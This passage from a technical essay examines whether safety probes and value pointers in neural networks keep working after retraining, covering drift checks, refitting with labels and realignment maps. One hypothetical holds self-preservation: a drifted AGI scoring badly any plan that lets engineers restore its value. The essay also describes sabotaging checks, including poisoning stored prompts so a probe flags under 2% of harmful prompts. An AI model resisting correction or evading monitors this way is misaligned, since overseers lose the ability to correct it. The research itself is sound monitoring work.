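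The researchers recorded predictions for 63 combinations from the later batch before they had any scores for it. The two-moment model predicted the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 for 57 of them, but most of the rates had hardly moved, which made them easy to predict. Among the 22 that had moved by more than a factor of 1.5, the model was that accurate for 17, compared with 9 for a version that allowed only a slide.

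To turn the model into a check, a deployer runs the stored benign prompts that originally set the threshold T through the new network, computes the new average and spread, and assumes that the scores follow a bell curve:

estimated change in rate = P(Z > (T − μ₁)/σ₁) / P(Z > (T − μ₀)/σ₀)

Z is a random draw from N(0, 1). The check raises an alarm if the result is at least 2 or at most 0.5. For the upward shift in the opening example, the result is 9.2%/1%, or about 9. Shire and Kim tested the check against the rates on other benign prompts, along with two other checks that need only the stored prompts.

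| Check | Damaged combinations flagged | Undamaged combinations cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Duan's AUC criteria | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated false-positive rate | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count of stored prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two whole sets of scores. It flagged almost half of the harmless updates because it reacts to any change in the scores, even one that moves none of them across the threshold. Counting the stored prompts that score past the threshold worked about as well as estimating their number from the average and spread. The count is simpler, but with 1,000 stored prompts and a 1% target it depends on only about ten of them, while the estimate uses them all.

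Shire and Kim compared whole representations in Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B using linear CKA, a similarity score that reaches 1 when two sets of activations are the same apart from rotation and overall scale. The score was at least 0.993 at every layer, yet the false-positive rate more than tripled. Because linear CKA ignores rotation, a high score doesn't show that a pointer still works.

All the checks on stored prompts use only non-examples. For a value attached to flourishing, engineers could easily store unrelated thoughts, such as sums and weather reports. Checking these would show whether the value had begun to spread to irrelevant things, but not whether it still covered flourishing. If every example in the opening case falls by 1 and the non-examples stay where they are, detection falls to 75%, but the false-positive rate remains exactly 1% and the AUC drops only from 0.998 to 0.983,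 which would pass Duan's criteria.

### Small turns that add up

A system that keeps learning needs a check after every update, and someone has to decide which earlier version to compare the new one with. Suppose ten updates each turn a concept direction by 9 degrees. The cosine between consecutive versions is always 0.988. If all the turns go the same way, they add up to 90 degrees, and the original pointer no longer responds to the concept.

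If each turn is instead in a direction at right angles to all the earlier ones, the new component adds nothing to the cosine with the original, so the cosines multiply, as they did for the unrelated 30-degree turns. After ten updates, the cosine with the original is (cos 9°)¹⁰, or about 0.88, a total turn of only 28 degrees.

A team that compared each version only with the previous one, and accepted any cosine above 0.95, would approve all ten updates in both scenarios. Comparing each version with the original would reveal the steady turn at the third update, when the cosine falls to 0.89. The AUC would reveal it later. Suppose examples and non-examples start 4 standard deviations apart, as before, and the non-examples keep their scores. After six turns in the same direction, or 54 degrees in total, the old pointer's AUC has fallen by 0.046 to 0.952, which still passes Duan's criteria, but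 its detection rate has dropped from 95% to 51%.

A turn of 9 degrees is realistic for a modest amount of training. In *Capsule Lens* (2026), 200 steps of a reinforcement-learning method called PPO turned the plotted concept directions by about 11 to 15 degrees at one late layer. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), which studies reasoning and memorization, reports a much larger turn, with an average cosine of 0.45 between the directions before and after one run of reinforcement learning. The tiny movements in Tsatsos's preliminary run are therefore not a general rule.

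Fewer measurements cover several rounds of retraining. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) fine-tuned two chat models on three ordinary tasks in succession: writing code, summarizing German news and answering science questions. They tracked the direction that separates prompts a model should refuse from harmless ones. After all three tasks, the cosine similarity between the new and original directions was 0.737 in Mistral-7B and 0.891 in Llama-3-8B, meaning the direction had turned by about 43 and 27 degrees.

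It is still unclear whether successive turns accumulate or scatter, but some evidence points towards accumulation. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) describes a sustained, gradual drift away from the starting direction over ten passes through the same training data, with the largest change early on. In *harmfulness directions in olmo*, an exploratory forum post, Maruyama and Pace compared 39 versions of one model saved during its training. Neighbouring versions had similar directions for harmfulness, and the difference grew as the versions got further apart. Xu (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training*, found that a single direction accounted for 60% to 80% of how far a small language model's weights moved during training. After the training objective changed, the main direction of movement was about 71 degrees from the early one.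 These results measure the movement of weights rather than concepts, but they suggest that repeated rounds of similar training could push a network the same way each time.

Sampling error can hide a small turn too. Varshney estimated a concept direction in one network twice, from two separate halves of the same collection of prompts. The expected cosine between the two estimates is roughly

1/(1 + 4/κ), with κ = nρ²/d

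Here n is the number of prompts of each kind in the whole collection, d is the length of the activation vector, and ρ is the distance between the two group averages divided by the spread within a group. With 256 prompts of each kind, the cosine was between 0.979 and 0.994, depending on the layer, even though the network had not changed. A team that collected new examples for every update could therefore mistake a real turn of 9 degrees for noise. Running the same prompts through both versions of the network cancels much of this error.

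Engineers who monitor other kinds of software face the same choice of reference. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), a paper on online shopping data, distinguishes a moving reference, taken from the recent past, from a fixed one. *MOSS* (2026), a monitoring system for search and recommendations, compares each run with the previous seven days, then compares those seven days with the last thirty to catch declines too slow for the first comparison to detect. A gap of one point triggers a warning. But the thirty-day average also moves, so a score that fell steadily by 0.08 points a day would keep the gap at about 0.9 points and never trigger a warning, even after losing almost five points in two months. A check on a value pointer therefore needs a reference that stays fixed from the day of the edit.

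Even a cosine with the original direction measures only how far the direction has moved, not whether the move did any harm. Tsatsos found turns of up to 35 degrees that hardly affected a probe's AUC. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiment, Mistral complied with about 70% of harmful requests after ordinary fine-tuning and with 1% when the fine-tuning included examples of safe refusals. The cosines were 0.737 and 0.718, too close to show which model complied more often.

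### What labelled test cases can miss

The most direct check is to keep a set of labelled examples and non-examples out of all training, run them through every new version, and count how many of each reach the threshold. This would detect the shifts in the opening example, the loss of examples that the stored non-examples could not reveal, and the steady turn. It works only for the kinds of case in the set, and an average can hide the loss of one kind. Suppose one in twenty examples of flourishing concerns freedom from coercion, and an update lowers their scores to the level of non-examples. Overall detection falls from 95% to 91% and the AUC falls to 0.973, but the value no longer covers freedom from coercion. Counting each kind separately would reveal the loss.

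Separate counts also help against sabotage. Shire and Kim showed that whoever produces an update can defeat both the AUC criteria and the label-free estimate, but a count of held-out harmful prompts in each category exposed the damage. They devised that count after seeing the results, and nobody who knew about it tried to evade it.

A pointer can also pass a labelled test because it tracks something that accompanies the concept. If every example of flourishing in a test set showed smiling people, a pointer to smiles would pass before and after every update. Tsatsos's probes kept their high AUC through distillation, but they flagged 29% to 42% of a separate set of benign prompts that sound harmful, so they were partly detecting the appearance of harm. Maruyama and Pace obtained an AUC of about 0.9 from a network near the very start of training, when it could have had hardly any concept of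 harm. When they reworded the test prompts, the AUC fell to between 0.6 and 0.8.

Thresholds can fail in unfamiliar situations even if the network stays the same. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) found that a change in the inputs can make a chosen threshold unreliable while the ranking still holds. It is also difficult to keep test cases out of training. Shire and Kim found 763 of their own evaluation prompts in one of their fine-tuning datasets, and this separation would be even harder to maintain for a system that learned continually from the open world.

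For a goal, the most dangerous errors may be too rare for a test set of ordinary size to catch reliably. Suppose an update gives one non-example in a thousand a score of 10 and leaves the rest unchanged. The AUC falls by 0.001, the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 1.1%, and the label-free estimate of the increase is about a third, which is much too small to trigger an alarm. A test set of 1,000 non-examples has a 37% chance of containing none of the affected cases. But a planner that searches thousands of possible plans for the highest score would probably find an affected case and choose it, because genuine examples of flourishing score about 4 and almost never reach 10.

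## Can the concept be found again from labelled examples?

If further training moves a concept, engineers can look for it again in the way they found it the first time. They keep inputs that people have labelled as examples or non-examples, run them through the updated network, and fit a new pointer to the resulting activity. This is refitting, and it works without any knowledge of how far the concept has moved or in which direction. For a value attached to human flourishing, it would go like this:

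1. Before the edit, the engineers collect descriptions or videos of flourishing and miserable lives, and set some kinds aside for testing. They store the inputs themselves, because activation vectors from the old network are no use for fitting a pointer to the new one.
2. After a round of training, they pause the system, run the stored inputs through it and record the new activation vectors.
3. They fit new values of w and b to these vectors and their labels.
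4. They test the new pointer on the cases they set aside, counting the errors for each kind separately.
5. They attach the value to the new pointer and remove it from the old one.

The last step raises a problem of scale. Doubling every number in w and b leaves the ranking of lives unchanged, but it doubles the weight of flourishing relative to everything else the system values. The engineers would therefore have to rescale the new pointer, for instance until its scores on the stored examples have the same average and spread as they had on the day of the edit.

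### What refitting recovers

Refitting usually works for safety monitors. In Duan's 42 test cells, it recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUC. At that rate, a probe whose AUC had fallen from 0.95 to 0.80 would return to 0.947. Refitting can help a little even when the old probe has hardly degraded. The probes that Tsatsos trained directly on the successor models beat the transferred ones by 0.006 to 0.033 in AUC.

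A repair that takes less work is to keep w and reset only the threshold. Shire and Kim did this with stored or fresh benign prompts. In the nine cases of their earlier batch, the false-positive rate returned to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. But a new threshold can't restore a weakened signal. Across all of Duan's updates, detection at a false-positive rate of 1% fell by a median of 10 percentage points for the harmfulness monitor and 12 for the high-stakes one.

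An attacker could also sabotage the stored prompts. With 1,000 benign prompts and a 1% target, the threshold is about the tenth-highest score. Shire and Kim replaced 1% of the prompts with harmful ones that the probe scored very highly. These took the top ten scores and raised the threshold to their level, and the probe then flagged less than 2% of harmful prompts.

AI companies already treat refitting as routine. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, a paper from Anthropic and the University of Washington, write that each new model needs a retrained probe, which requires new labels. Some old labels should remain usable, since a request for help with a bomb is harmful whichever model receives it. Labels for a model's own behaviour, such as whether it was lying, no longer apply when the next model behaves differently. Examples of flourishing would remain valid, which gives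 Byrnes another reason to prefer flourishing to corrigibility.

The label sets vary in size. Kramár and colleagues trained their Gemini probes on 3,175 prompts, and cybersecurity experts labelled most of the attacks. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used about 70,000 prompts that Claude models had generated from a written "constitution" of permitted and restricted content. A developer with such a document can produce new labels for every update, though their quality depends on how well the generating model has learned the concept.

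Wu and Wei measured how many labels a probe needs. They trained probes on 20 models with between 32 and a million labels, and found that the error (1 minus the AUC) falls towards a floor. For one type of probe, which judged whether factual statements were true, the errors in the Qwen2.5 family roughly followed

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B/(B + D√N)

N is the number of parameters (weights) in billions, D is the number of labels, B is 3,400, and the floor E(N) is 0.15 × N^(−0.22). With no labels, the error is 0.5, the same as guessing. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, needed 8,200 labels to get halfway from guessing to its floor, while the largest, with 72 billion, needed 240. By the formula, getting within 0.05 of the floor takes about 26,000 labels for the smallest model and 3,000 for the largest. These figures are rough, because the formula misses the measured errors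 by 0.03 on average.

The trend is encouraging for refitting, since a capable system should need fewer labels. But even after a million labels, the probe on the largest model still ranked a true and a false statement the wrong way round in about one pair in eighteen (an error floor of 0.056), and more labels of the same kind would hardly have helped.

A successful refit also shows that a probe can read the concept somewhere in the network, but not that the network uses the activity the probe reads. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a language model through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code. The model's accuracy at recalling information from its prompt fell from 59% to 51% in one test condition, while the accuracy of refitted probes showed no trend. If a network held two copies of a concept and used only one for planning, engineers who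 refitted a value to the other copy would pass their own test but have little influence on the plans.

### Two pointers that agree on every label

Labels can also fit more than one feature. Suppose that after more training, the toy network's first number still encodes flourishing and its second encodes how often people say they are content. The stored flourishing lives are now at (3, 5) and the miserable ones at (1, 1). The old pointer, w = (1, 0) and b = −2, still gives them +1 and −1.

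The engineers refit anyway, pointing w along the difference between the two averages, (2, 4), and scaling it so that the stored cases again score +1 and −1. This gives w = (0.2, 0.4) and b = −1.6.

| Case | Activation vector | Old pointer | New pointer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored flourishing lives | (3, 5) | +1 | +1 |
| Stored miserable lives | (1, 1) | −1 | −1 |
| Miserable people who are afraid to complain | (1, 5) | −1 | +0.6 |
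| Flourishing people who grumble | (3, 1) | +1 | −0.6 |

Both pointers fit every stored label perfectly, but they disagree about the two new cases. The engineers have replaced a sound pointer with one that mostly tracks what people say about their lives, and no test on their stored labels could have revealed this. A single labelled example of frightened people would have prevented it. With (1, 5) labelled −1, the three kinds of case give three equations in three unknowns, whose only solution is the old pointer.

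Real networks leave much more room for this. An activation vector in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, so a linear probe has 4,097 unknowns, and Tsatsos had only 450 labelled prompts. If a probe can give all of them exactly the desired scores, it can be changed in at least 3,647 independent ways without affecting those scores. Fitting methods choose among these probes by a general rule, usually one that favours small weights. That rule gives more weight to whatever differs most between the two groups, which is why the toy refit put more weight on stated contentment (a difference of 4) than on flourishing (a difference of 2).

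In most datasets of harmful and harmless requests, the harmful ones use recognizably different words, so a probe could do well just by detecting keywords. To test for this, Tsatsos trained classifiers that used only the text of the prompts. The best one counted sequences of three to five characters and learned a weight for each. He compared it with the probes on XSTest, where safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words, and on prompts from a second benchmark, OR-Bench, which he had not used for training.

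| Classifier | AUC on XSTest | AUC on OR-Bench | Harmless but alarming OR-Bench prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.728 | 0.640 | – |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 29% |
| Probe on Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 35% |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 42% |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 29% |

On XSTest, the probes beat the text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20, so they were using information beyond the words. On OR-Bench, the lead was only 0.03 for Llama. The probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions, so their false alarms came mainly from instructions that only looked harmful. Their training labels had not separated actual harm from the appearance of harm.

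Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found a more extreme case in *False Sense of Security*. They trained probes to distinguish harmful questions from a general collection of harmless instructions. The probe on Llama-3.1-70B correctly classified 99.4% of held-out prompts from the same sources, but recognized only 0.5% and 0.4% of the harmful prompts in two other collections. Random guessing would have recognized far more, so the probe must have relied on a feature that made the new harmful prompts look harmless. That feature may have been phrasing, if the new harmful prompts were commands like the harmless instructions in the training set.

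Wang and colleagues then replaced the harmful content of prompts but kept their form, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions as harmful. After a language model reworded them, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% as harmless.

Refitting on a new network with the same labels doesn't solve this problem. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) reports that a direction indicating whether a model is complying with a request worked in new scenarios but not for a different genre of compliance, and that refitting on fine-tuned models didn't remove that limit. Duan's 98% doesn't rule out the problem either, because his held-out prompts came from the same datasets as the ones he used for fitting.

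Better labels can reduce the ambiguity. Wu and Wei built their datasets from minimal pairs, which share all their words except those that decide the label. In one pair, the harmful request asks which printer "turns out passable twenty pound notes at home", and the harmless one asks about stage money. With only 32 labels, a probe came close to a perfect AUC on some older public datasets, but probes performed near chance on the minimal pairs for true and false statements. A team that easily recovers its concept from a few dozen examples may therefore have recovered something simpler.

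Engineers could also use the old pointer to choose new cases for labelling. They would run many unlabelled inputs through the updated network, select those on which the old and new pointers disagree, and ask reviewers to judge them. In the toy network, this would quickly find the frightened people and the grumblers. If the concept were human flourishing, the reviewers would also disagree about many of the disputed cases. The method fails if both pointers make the same mistake, or if a case on which they would disagree has not happened yet.

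### Between one refit and the next

People who maintain a monitor can often avoid using a stale probe by keeping the old model in service until the new probe passes its tests. A brain-like AGI that learns as it acts cannot do this, so its pointer is always at least slightly out of date.

Refitting more often helps a monitor more than it helps a planner. Suppose a concept direction turns by 9 degrees in each round of training. If engineers refit after every second round, the pointer can be off by 18 degrees, which by the cosine formula removes 4.9% of the separation between examples and non-examples. Refitting after every round cuts the worst loss to 1.2%, about a quarter as much. But the score a planner can gain by moving one unit along an irrelevant direction depends on the sine of the angle, so it only halves, from 0.31 to 0.16.

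A fixed refitting schedule may also be a poor match for the drift. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares probe directions at successive training stages of the OLMo models. The cosine between the base model's direction and those of the later stages was 0.72 for the smaller model and 0.83 for the larger, which correspond to rotations of about 44 and 34 degrees. Among the later stages, the cosine never fell below 0.998. A team refitting at equal intervals could be too late for the one large change and waste effort on the small ones. The rotation can be larger when the probe's score is part of the training signal. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), refitted probes rotated by up to about 90 degrees.

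Some effects of a stale value would outlast the next refit, because habits and subgoals can acquire value of their own. If the pointer tracks stated contentment instead of flourishing for a month, the system may come to value opinion surveys and flattering news, and moving the main value back to flourishing would not remove those learned values.

The system would also judge the next refit by its current value. If it now values stated contentment, a plan that lets engineers restore flourishing as its value may score badly, because the restored system would do less to make people say they are content. Byrnes's original edit would happen before the system could resist, but refits would have to continue after that, for as long as the world model keeps learning.

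Labels go out of date too. Wu and Wei's factual statements cover relations such as birthplace and political party, and a politician can change party. Kramár and colleagues' examples of harmless prompts include a request to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach exploited a software flaw. In early 2017, when many servers still had that flaw, the same explanation could have helped an attacker.

If a random share ε of the labels on each side is wrong, the difference between the group averages shrinks to (1 − 2ε) of its length but keeps its direction. With 5% of labels wrong, it keeps 90% of its length. Correlated errors do more harm. If many of the stored examples of flourishing lives are set in a mining town, and doctors later find that the mine was poisoning the residents, every refit will pull the value back towards life in that town until somebody corrects the labels.

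### Where a constant correction could come from

Refitting after every small change to the network would almost eliminate the stale interval. Some reinforcement-learning systems already do something close to this. Dreamer (Hafner et al., *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, 2023) stores its observations, actions and rewards. During training, it replays stretches of this record through its current world model, which turns each moment into a vector of internal activity. A reward predictor estimates the reward from that vector, and training adjusts both the predictor and the world model to reduce the error. Dreamer learns to act from simulated sequences of events, which it evaluates using the predicted rewards.

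The reward predictor is a pointer, and the stored rewards are its labels. Because training updates the predictor along with the world model, the pointer is unlikely to become outdated. Further experience can also resolve some ambiguities in the labels. Suppose every reward so far came in a room with a gold door, and the predictor has attached value to the door. The agent walks to a gold door in another room and gets no reward, and this result is stored as a new label. The mistake has supplied the example needed to distinguish the door from the actual source of reward. All of this depends on a reward that comes from outside the network, such as the score in a video game.

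Neural codes in brains also drift. Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues (2021), in *Representational Drift in Primary Olfactory Cortex*, recorded from the same neurons in mice for weeks while exposing them to smells. The activity distinguished the smells on any given day, but a linear classifier trained on the first day's recordings performed close to chance after 32 days, just as a frozen probe fails when a network's coordinates drift. Daily exposure to a smell slowed the drift. Teaching the mice to fear a smell did not stabilize its code, which suggests that attaching a strong value to a concept may not hold it in place.

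Other parts of the brain may follow the drifting code without an external teaching signal. Rule and O'Leary (2022), in *Self-Healing Codes*, simulated a neuron that takes its input from a drifting population. The neuron strengthens its connections to cells that are active when it fires, and adjusts itself to keep its overall activity steady. If 5 of 100 input cells change what they respond to, the other 95 still make the neuron fire at the right moments, and it strengthens its connections to whichever changed cells are active at those moments. The neuron corrects itself using its own output, which is reliable only while most of the input cells still drive it at the right moments. If 60 cells changed at once, the neuron might learn the wrong pattern.

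A value pointer could follow its concept in this way, with the concept's latest scores serving as labels for the next refit. But errors would then accumulate. If each refit added an unrelated error of 3 degrees, the cosine with the correct direction would fall to 0.87 after 100 refits and to 0.25 after 1,000. Refitting to human labels avoids this accumulation because each fit starts from the same judgments.

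Brain-computer interfaces, which let paralysed people control a cursor or write by thought, also need an outside signal, because the recorded brain activity changes over days as electrodes shift and neurons alter their behaviour. Technicians often recalibrate by asking the user to attempt known movements, so that the intended movement supplies the label. *Plug-and-Play Stability for Intracortical Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Fan, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that avoided these sessions for a participant who wrote by imagining handwriting. Because people usually mean to write sensible English, a language model could supply the labels by correcting the decoded text. Retraining on the corrected text kept the system accurate for more than a year.

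Human flourishing has no equivalent of a game score. In Byrnes's picture of the brain, enjoyment partly plays the role of the score. If the code for "hiking" drifts, the next enjoyable hike attaches value to the new code. An AGI would get no comparable signal each time a stranger's life went well unless its designers wrote a reward function for flourishing, which the pointer was meant to make unnecessary. Byrnes's patch prevents the inserted desire from fading, but it would also block much of the learning that could have kept the desire attached to the concept as the code changed.

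The most promising automatic signal is probably language. Engineers could repeat Byrnes's measurement of which neurons respond to the words "human flourishing", using new videos, for as long as people use the phrase. This would supply labels steadily and at almost no cost, but the labels would reflect what people call flourishing, which a system powerful enough to influence public conversation could change. The engineers would still need reviewers who look at how people's lives are going, to provide a signal the system could not influence so easily, but those reviewers can judge only a small fraction of what the system does.

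## Can the old pointer be translated to the new network without labels?

Refitting replaces the old pointer with one built from human judgments. If further training has only moved the concept to different coordinates, engineers may not need those judgments. They can run the same inputs through both versions of the network, work out how the coordinates changed, and apply that change to the pointer. Any inputs that both versions can process will do, even recipes and weather reports. A realignment map is a function that converts activation vectors from one version's coordinates to the other's.

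When the engineers make the edit, they store some ordinary inputs along with the activation vectors the network produces for them. After more training, they run the same inputs through the updated network, so each input has an old vector h and a new vector h′. They then fit a map from the new vectors to the old ones.

In the toy network, flourishing lives are at (3, 1), miserable lives are at (1, 1), and the pointer is w = (1, 0), b = −2. Suppose training rotates every activation vector by about 37 degrees. Flourishing lives move to (1.8, 2.6) and miserable ones to (0.2, 1.4), and the old pointer now scores them at −0.2 and −1.8. The engineers have two stored inputs:

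| Input | Old vector | New vector |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Weather report | (0, 1) | (−0.6, 0.8) |

One rotation carries both new vectors back to the old ones:

old first number = 0.8 × new first + 0.6 × new second

old second number = −0.6 × new first + 0.8 × new second

It also maps (1.8, 2.6) back to (3, 1) and (0.2, 1.4) back to (1, 1), so the old pointer again scores flourishing lives at +1 and miserable ones at −1, without anyone having to label the lives.

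The system doesn't have to apply the map to every thought, because a linear map folds into the pointer. If the map is Ah′ + c, the score is

s = w·(Ah′ + c) + b = (Aᵀw)·h′ + (w·c + b)

In the example, the translated pointer is w = (0.8, 0.6) with b still −2.

### Fitting the map

Real activation vectors never match this neatly, so engineers look for the map with the smallest total error. Let hᵢ and h′ᵢ be the old and new vectors of the i-th input, after subtracting each network's average. An orthogonal Procrustes map allows only rotations and reflections, which preserve all lengths and angles:

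minimize Σ ‖hᵢ − Qh′ᵢ‖², where QᵀQ = I

The solution comes from the singular value decomposition of the matrix M = Σ hᵢh′ᵢᵀ. This decomposition factors M as USVᵀ, where U and Vᵀ are rotations (either may include a reflection) and S is a stretch along perpendicular axes. Dropping the stretch gives the best map, Q = UVᵀ.

Ridge regression allows stretching and shearing too, but penalizes large entries in the map:

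minimize Σ ‖hᵢ − Ah′ᵢ‖² + λ‖A‖²

The solution is A = M(Σ h′ᵢh′ᵢᵀ + λI)⁻¹. Setting λ to zero and putting the averages back gives the affine map (a linear map plus a constant shift) with the smallest squared error.

If the weather report had moved to (−1.2, 1.6), its vector would have doubled in length. No rotation could then match both inputs, but an affine map could. However, an affine map for vectors of 4,096 numbers has 4,097 unknowns for each number it predicts, so it can usually fit 1,000 inputs exactly even if each new vector is paired with the wrong old one. A rotation can't do this, because it preserves the distance between every two inputs. A close fit is therefore evidence of a good map only on inputs that the engineers did not use for fitting.

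### Earlier methods from image recognition

Researchers in continual learning encountered this problem in networks that learn to recognize new image classes in successive batches. Privacy or storage limits may prevent such a system from keeping its old images. It can instead keep the average activation vector of each old class and assign an image to the class with the nearest average. Further training changes the activations the network produces, so the stored averages no longer match them.

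Semantic drift compensation, which Lu Yu and colleagues introduced in 2020, estimates how far an old class has moved from the movement of nearby new images:

shift of μ = Σ uᵢ(h′ᵢ − hᵢ) / Σ uᵢ, with uᵢ = exp(−‖hᵢ − μ‖² / 2σ²)

Here μ is the stored average and σ controls how quickly an image's weight falls with its distance from μ. With σ = 1, an image at distance 1 gets a weight of 0.607 and one at distance 3 gets 0.011. If the near image moved by (1, 0) and the far one by (0, 1), the formula moves the average by (0.98, 0.02). The method assumes that inputs that start close together move together. If all the new images are far from the old class, the formula still returns an estimate, but a poor one.

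Two methods from 2024 addressed that weakness. Adversarial drift compensation, by Dipam Goswami and colleagues, makes small changes to the new images until the old network places them near the stored average, then measures how far the altered images move between the old network and the new one. It assumes that the altered images move the way real images of the old class would. Learnable drift compensation, by Alex Gomez-Villa and colleagues, uses the latest images to train a single map from old vectors to new ones, then applies it to every stored average. It assumes that the map also holds in regions where there were no images to fit it on.

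In 2026, researchers working on language models kept the single map but dropped the local averages and altered images. They can also fit the map on general text, not only on the latest training data.

### Repairs on language models

Duan fitted one map for each combination of model, update and layer, and used it for all four of his monitors. Of the 216 cells he tested, 105 had probes that had not degraded enough to need repair, and the maps repaired the probes in the other 111. He counted a probe as repaired if the map recovered at least half of its lost AUC or raised it above 0.70. This standard was lenient, but the typical recovery was close to complete. The privacy monitor had lost 0.13 to 0.15 in AUC and needed repair in 51 of its 54 cells. The maps restored its AUC to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. Maps fitted on shuffled pairs, and random rotations,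 made the probes much worse, so the successful maps must have captured a real correspondence between the old and new versions of the model.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) studied more severe drift in small networks trained on invented stories. In all three training runs, probe accuracy fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of further training. Probes also failed completely when moved between networks trained from different random starting points, in all six pairings. An affine map fitted on about 7,000 unlabelled pairs of activation vectors restored the probes in all nine cases.

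Dingeto then tried more restricted maps on three of these cases. A rotation recovered about half of the lost accuracy. Maps confined to one or four directions recovered almost nothing, while maps that changed 16 to 64 directions and were not pure rotations recovered nearly all of it. Only one of the three cases compared an earlier and a later version of the same network, so these results are weak evidence that a rotation would recover half of the lost accuracy after retraining.

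Reinforcement learning may cause drift that a map can mostly undo. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The coordinates of the activation vectors had drifted, but a linear map could correct them. The vectors' overall arrangement survived, as did what linear probes could read from them. However, training had irreversibly changed which inputs were close neighbours, and a linear map could not correct this.

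Maps do not always work across a chat model's usual training stages. Shire and Kim describe an anonymous conference submission, *Fighting the drift*, which followed probes through supervised training, preference training and reinforcement learning in two models. Most of the damage appeared after the supervised stage. Fitting a map without labels repaired much of it, but in some cases the mapped probe did worse than a refitted probe, or even worse than the old probe left unchanged. Duan's perfect record probably reflects the updates and the standard he chose, as well as the method.

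### Translating between different models

A map can even carry a pointer to a model from another developer. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) tested all 30 ordered pairs of six models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo families. They fitted Procrustes maps on 600 unlabelled sentences from a reading-comprehension dataset and translated probes built from the difference between two group averages. Except for sycophancy, the AUCs below come from the first 12 pairs tested. The last column gives the number of labelled examples a new probe needed to match a translated one, across all six models.

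| Test | Translated probe | New probe, full labels | Labels needed to match translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and harmful requests (hh-rlhf) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 19 |
| Harmful and merely alarming requests (XSTest) | 0.97 | 0.98 | 4 or fewer |
| True and false statements (TruthfulQA) | 0.82 | 0.87 | 21 |
| Mathematics problems (MATH-500) | 0.78 | 0.79 | 57 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.78 | – |

Separately trained models should be harder to align than two versions of one model, so these results are encouraging. They also show that translating the old pointer works only about as well as fitting a new one with a few dozen labels. Alpman and Altun recommend refitting whenever the original labelled texts are still available.

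That comparison uses AUC, though, and a translated pointer can preserve distinctions that a small set of labels does not cover. In the toy case of miserable people who are afraid to complain, the first number still encoded flourishing after training. Refitting shifted most of the weight to stated contentment because that also fit the labels. A map fitted on varied unlabelled text would have set the new first number equal to the old one and left w at (1, 0).

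Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken view, translated less well because its label depends on the model's behaviour. A prompt counts as positive if the model changes its answer to please the user, and different models do this on different prompts. When Alpman and Altun looked only at prompts that pushed against the model's original answer, 98% of the loss came from these differences in labels and almost none from a badly translated direction. Byrnes's alternative concept, corrigibility, would have the same problem.

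The layer may matter as well. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) fitted ridge maps between models at six depths and tested whether the second model could answer questions from the mapped activity. The maps worked only near the output, which agrees with Roeder and colleagues' theorem about the last layer. Alpman and Altun succeeded 60% of the way through the network, but they had to carry over only one direction, while answering questions requires almost all the information in the activity. Their less demanding test is the relevant one for a pointer. *Ventriloquist LLMs* also found that a map fitted on generic text preserved most of a fixed classifier's accuracy, without any labels from the classifier's own task.

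### Why a closer fit can make a worse pointer

Dingeto needed more than a rotation, but Alpman and Altun found that rotations worked best. They compared Procrustes, which fits a rotation, with five more flexible maps, including ridge regression and small neural networks. All five matched the old vectors more closely than Procrustes on held-out sentences, but translated the probes less well. The typical AUC over the first four tests was 0.88 for Procrustes and between 0.81 and 0.85 for the others. Procrustes still worked best when they increased the number of sentences to 20,000.

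This happens because some directions carry far more activity than others, and preserving the low-activity directions does little to reduce the total error that the fitting method minimizes. Suppose a network has not changed at all and the engineers fit a ridge map with λ = 1, averaging the squared error over examples instead of summing it. If the average squared activity in a direction is v, the map multiplies that direction by v/(v + 1). It keeps 99% of the activity in a direction with v = 100 but only 50% in one with v = 1, so a concept encoded along the second direction loses half its signal with little increase in total error.

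The most active quarter of the directions accounted for 97% of the variation in the reading-comprehension sentences, but 40% of the mathematics probe's squared weight was in the other three quarters. The ridge map shrank the least active quarter about seven times as strongly as the most active one, whereas a rotation doesn't shrink any direction.

Dingeto's success with an affine map is compatible with this. The story-trained networks had activation vectors of 256 numbers, so 7,000 pairs gave about 27 pairs per dimension, and the map was fitted and tested on the same kind of story. Alpman and Altun fitted their maps on one kind of text and used them on another. A flexible map therefore seems reasonable when the fitting inputs closely resemble those the pointer will be used on. If the value will have to be applied to unfamiliar plans, a rotation is probably safer, although it can't undo a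 stretch.

The choice of text also affects how well the map works. A map fitted on 600 sentences can recover at most 599 directions, and it discards anything outside them. Replacing the reading-comprehension sentences with an equal number drawn from prose, code, dialogue and several languages raised the AUC for detecting prompt injection (hidden instructions meant to hijack a model) from 0.78 to 0.89. A team translating a pointer to flourishing should likewise include many texts about people's lives, but would not have to label them.

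### Thresholds after realignment

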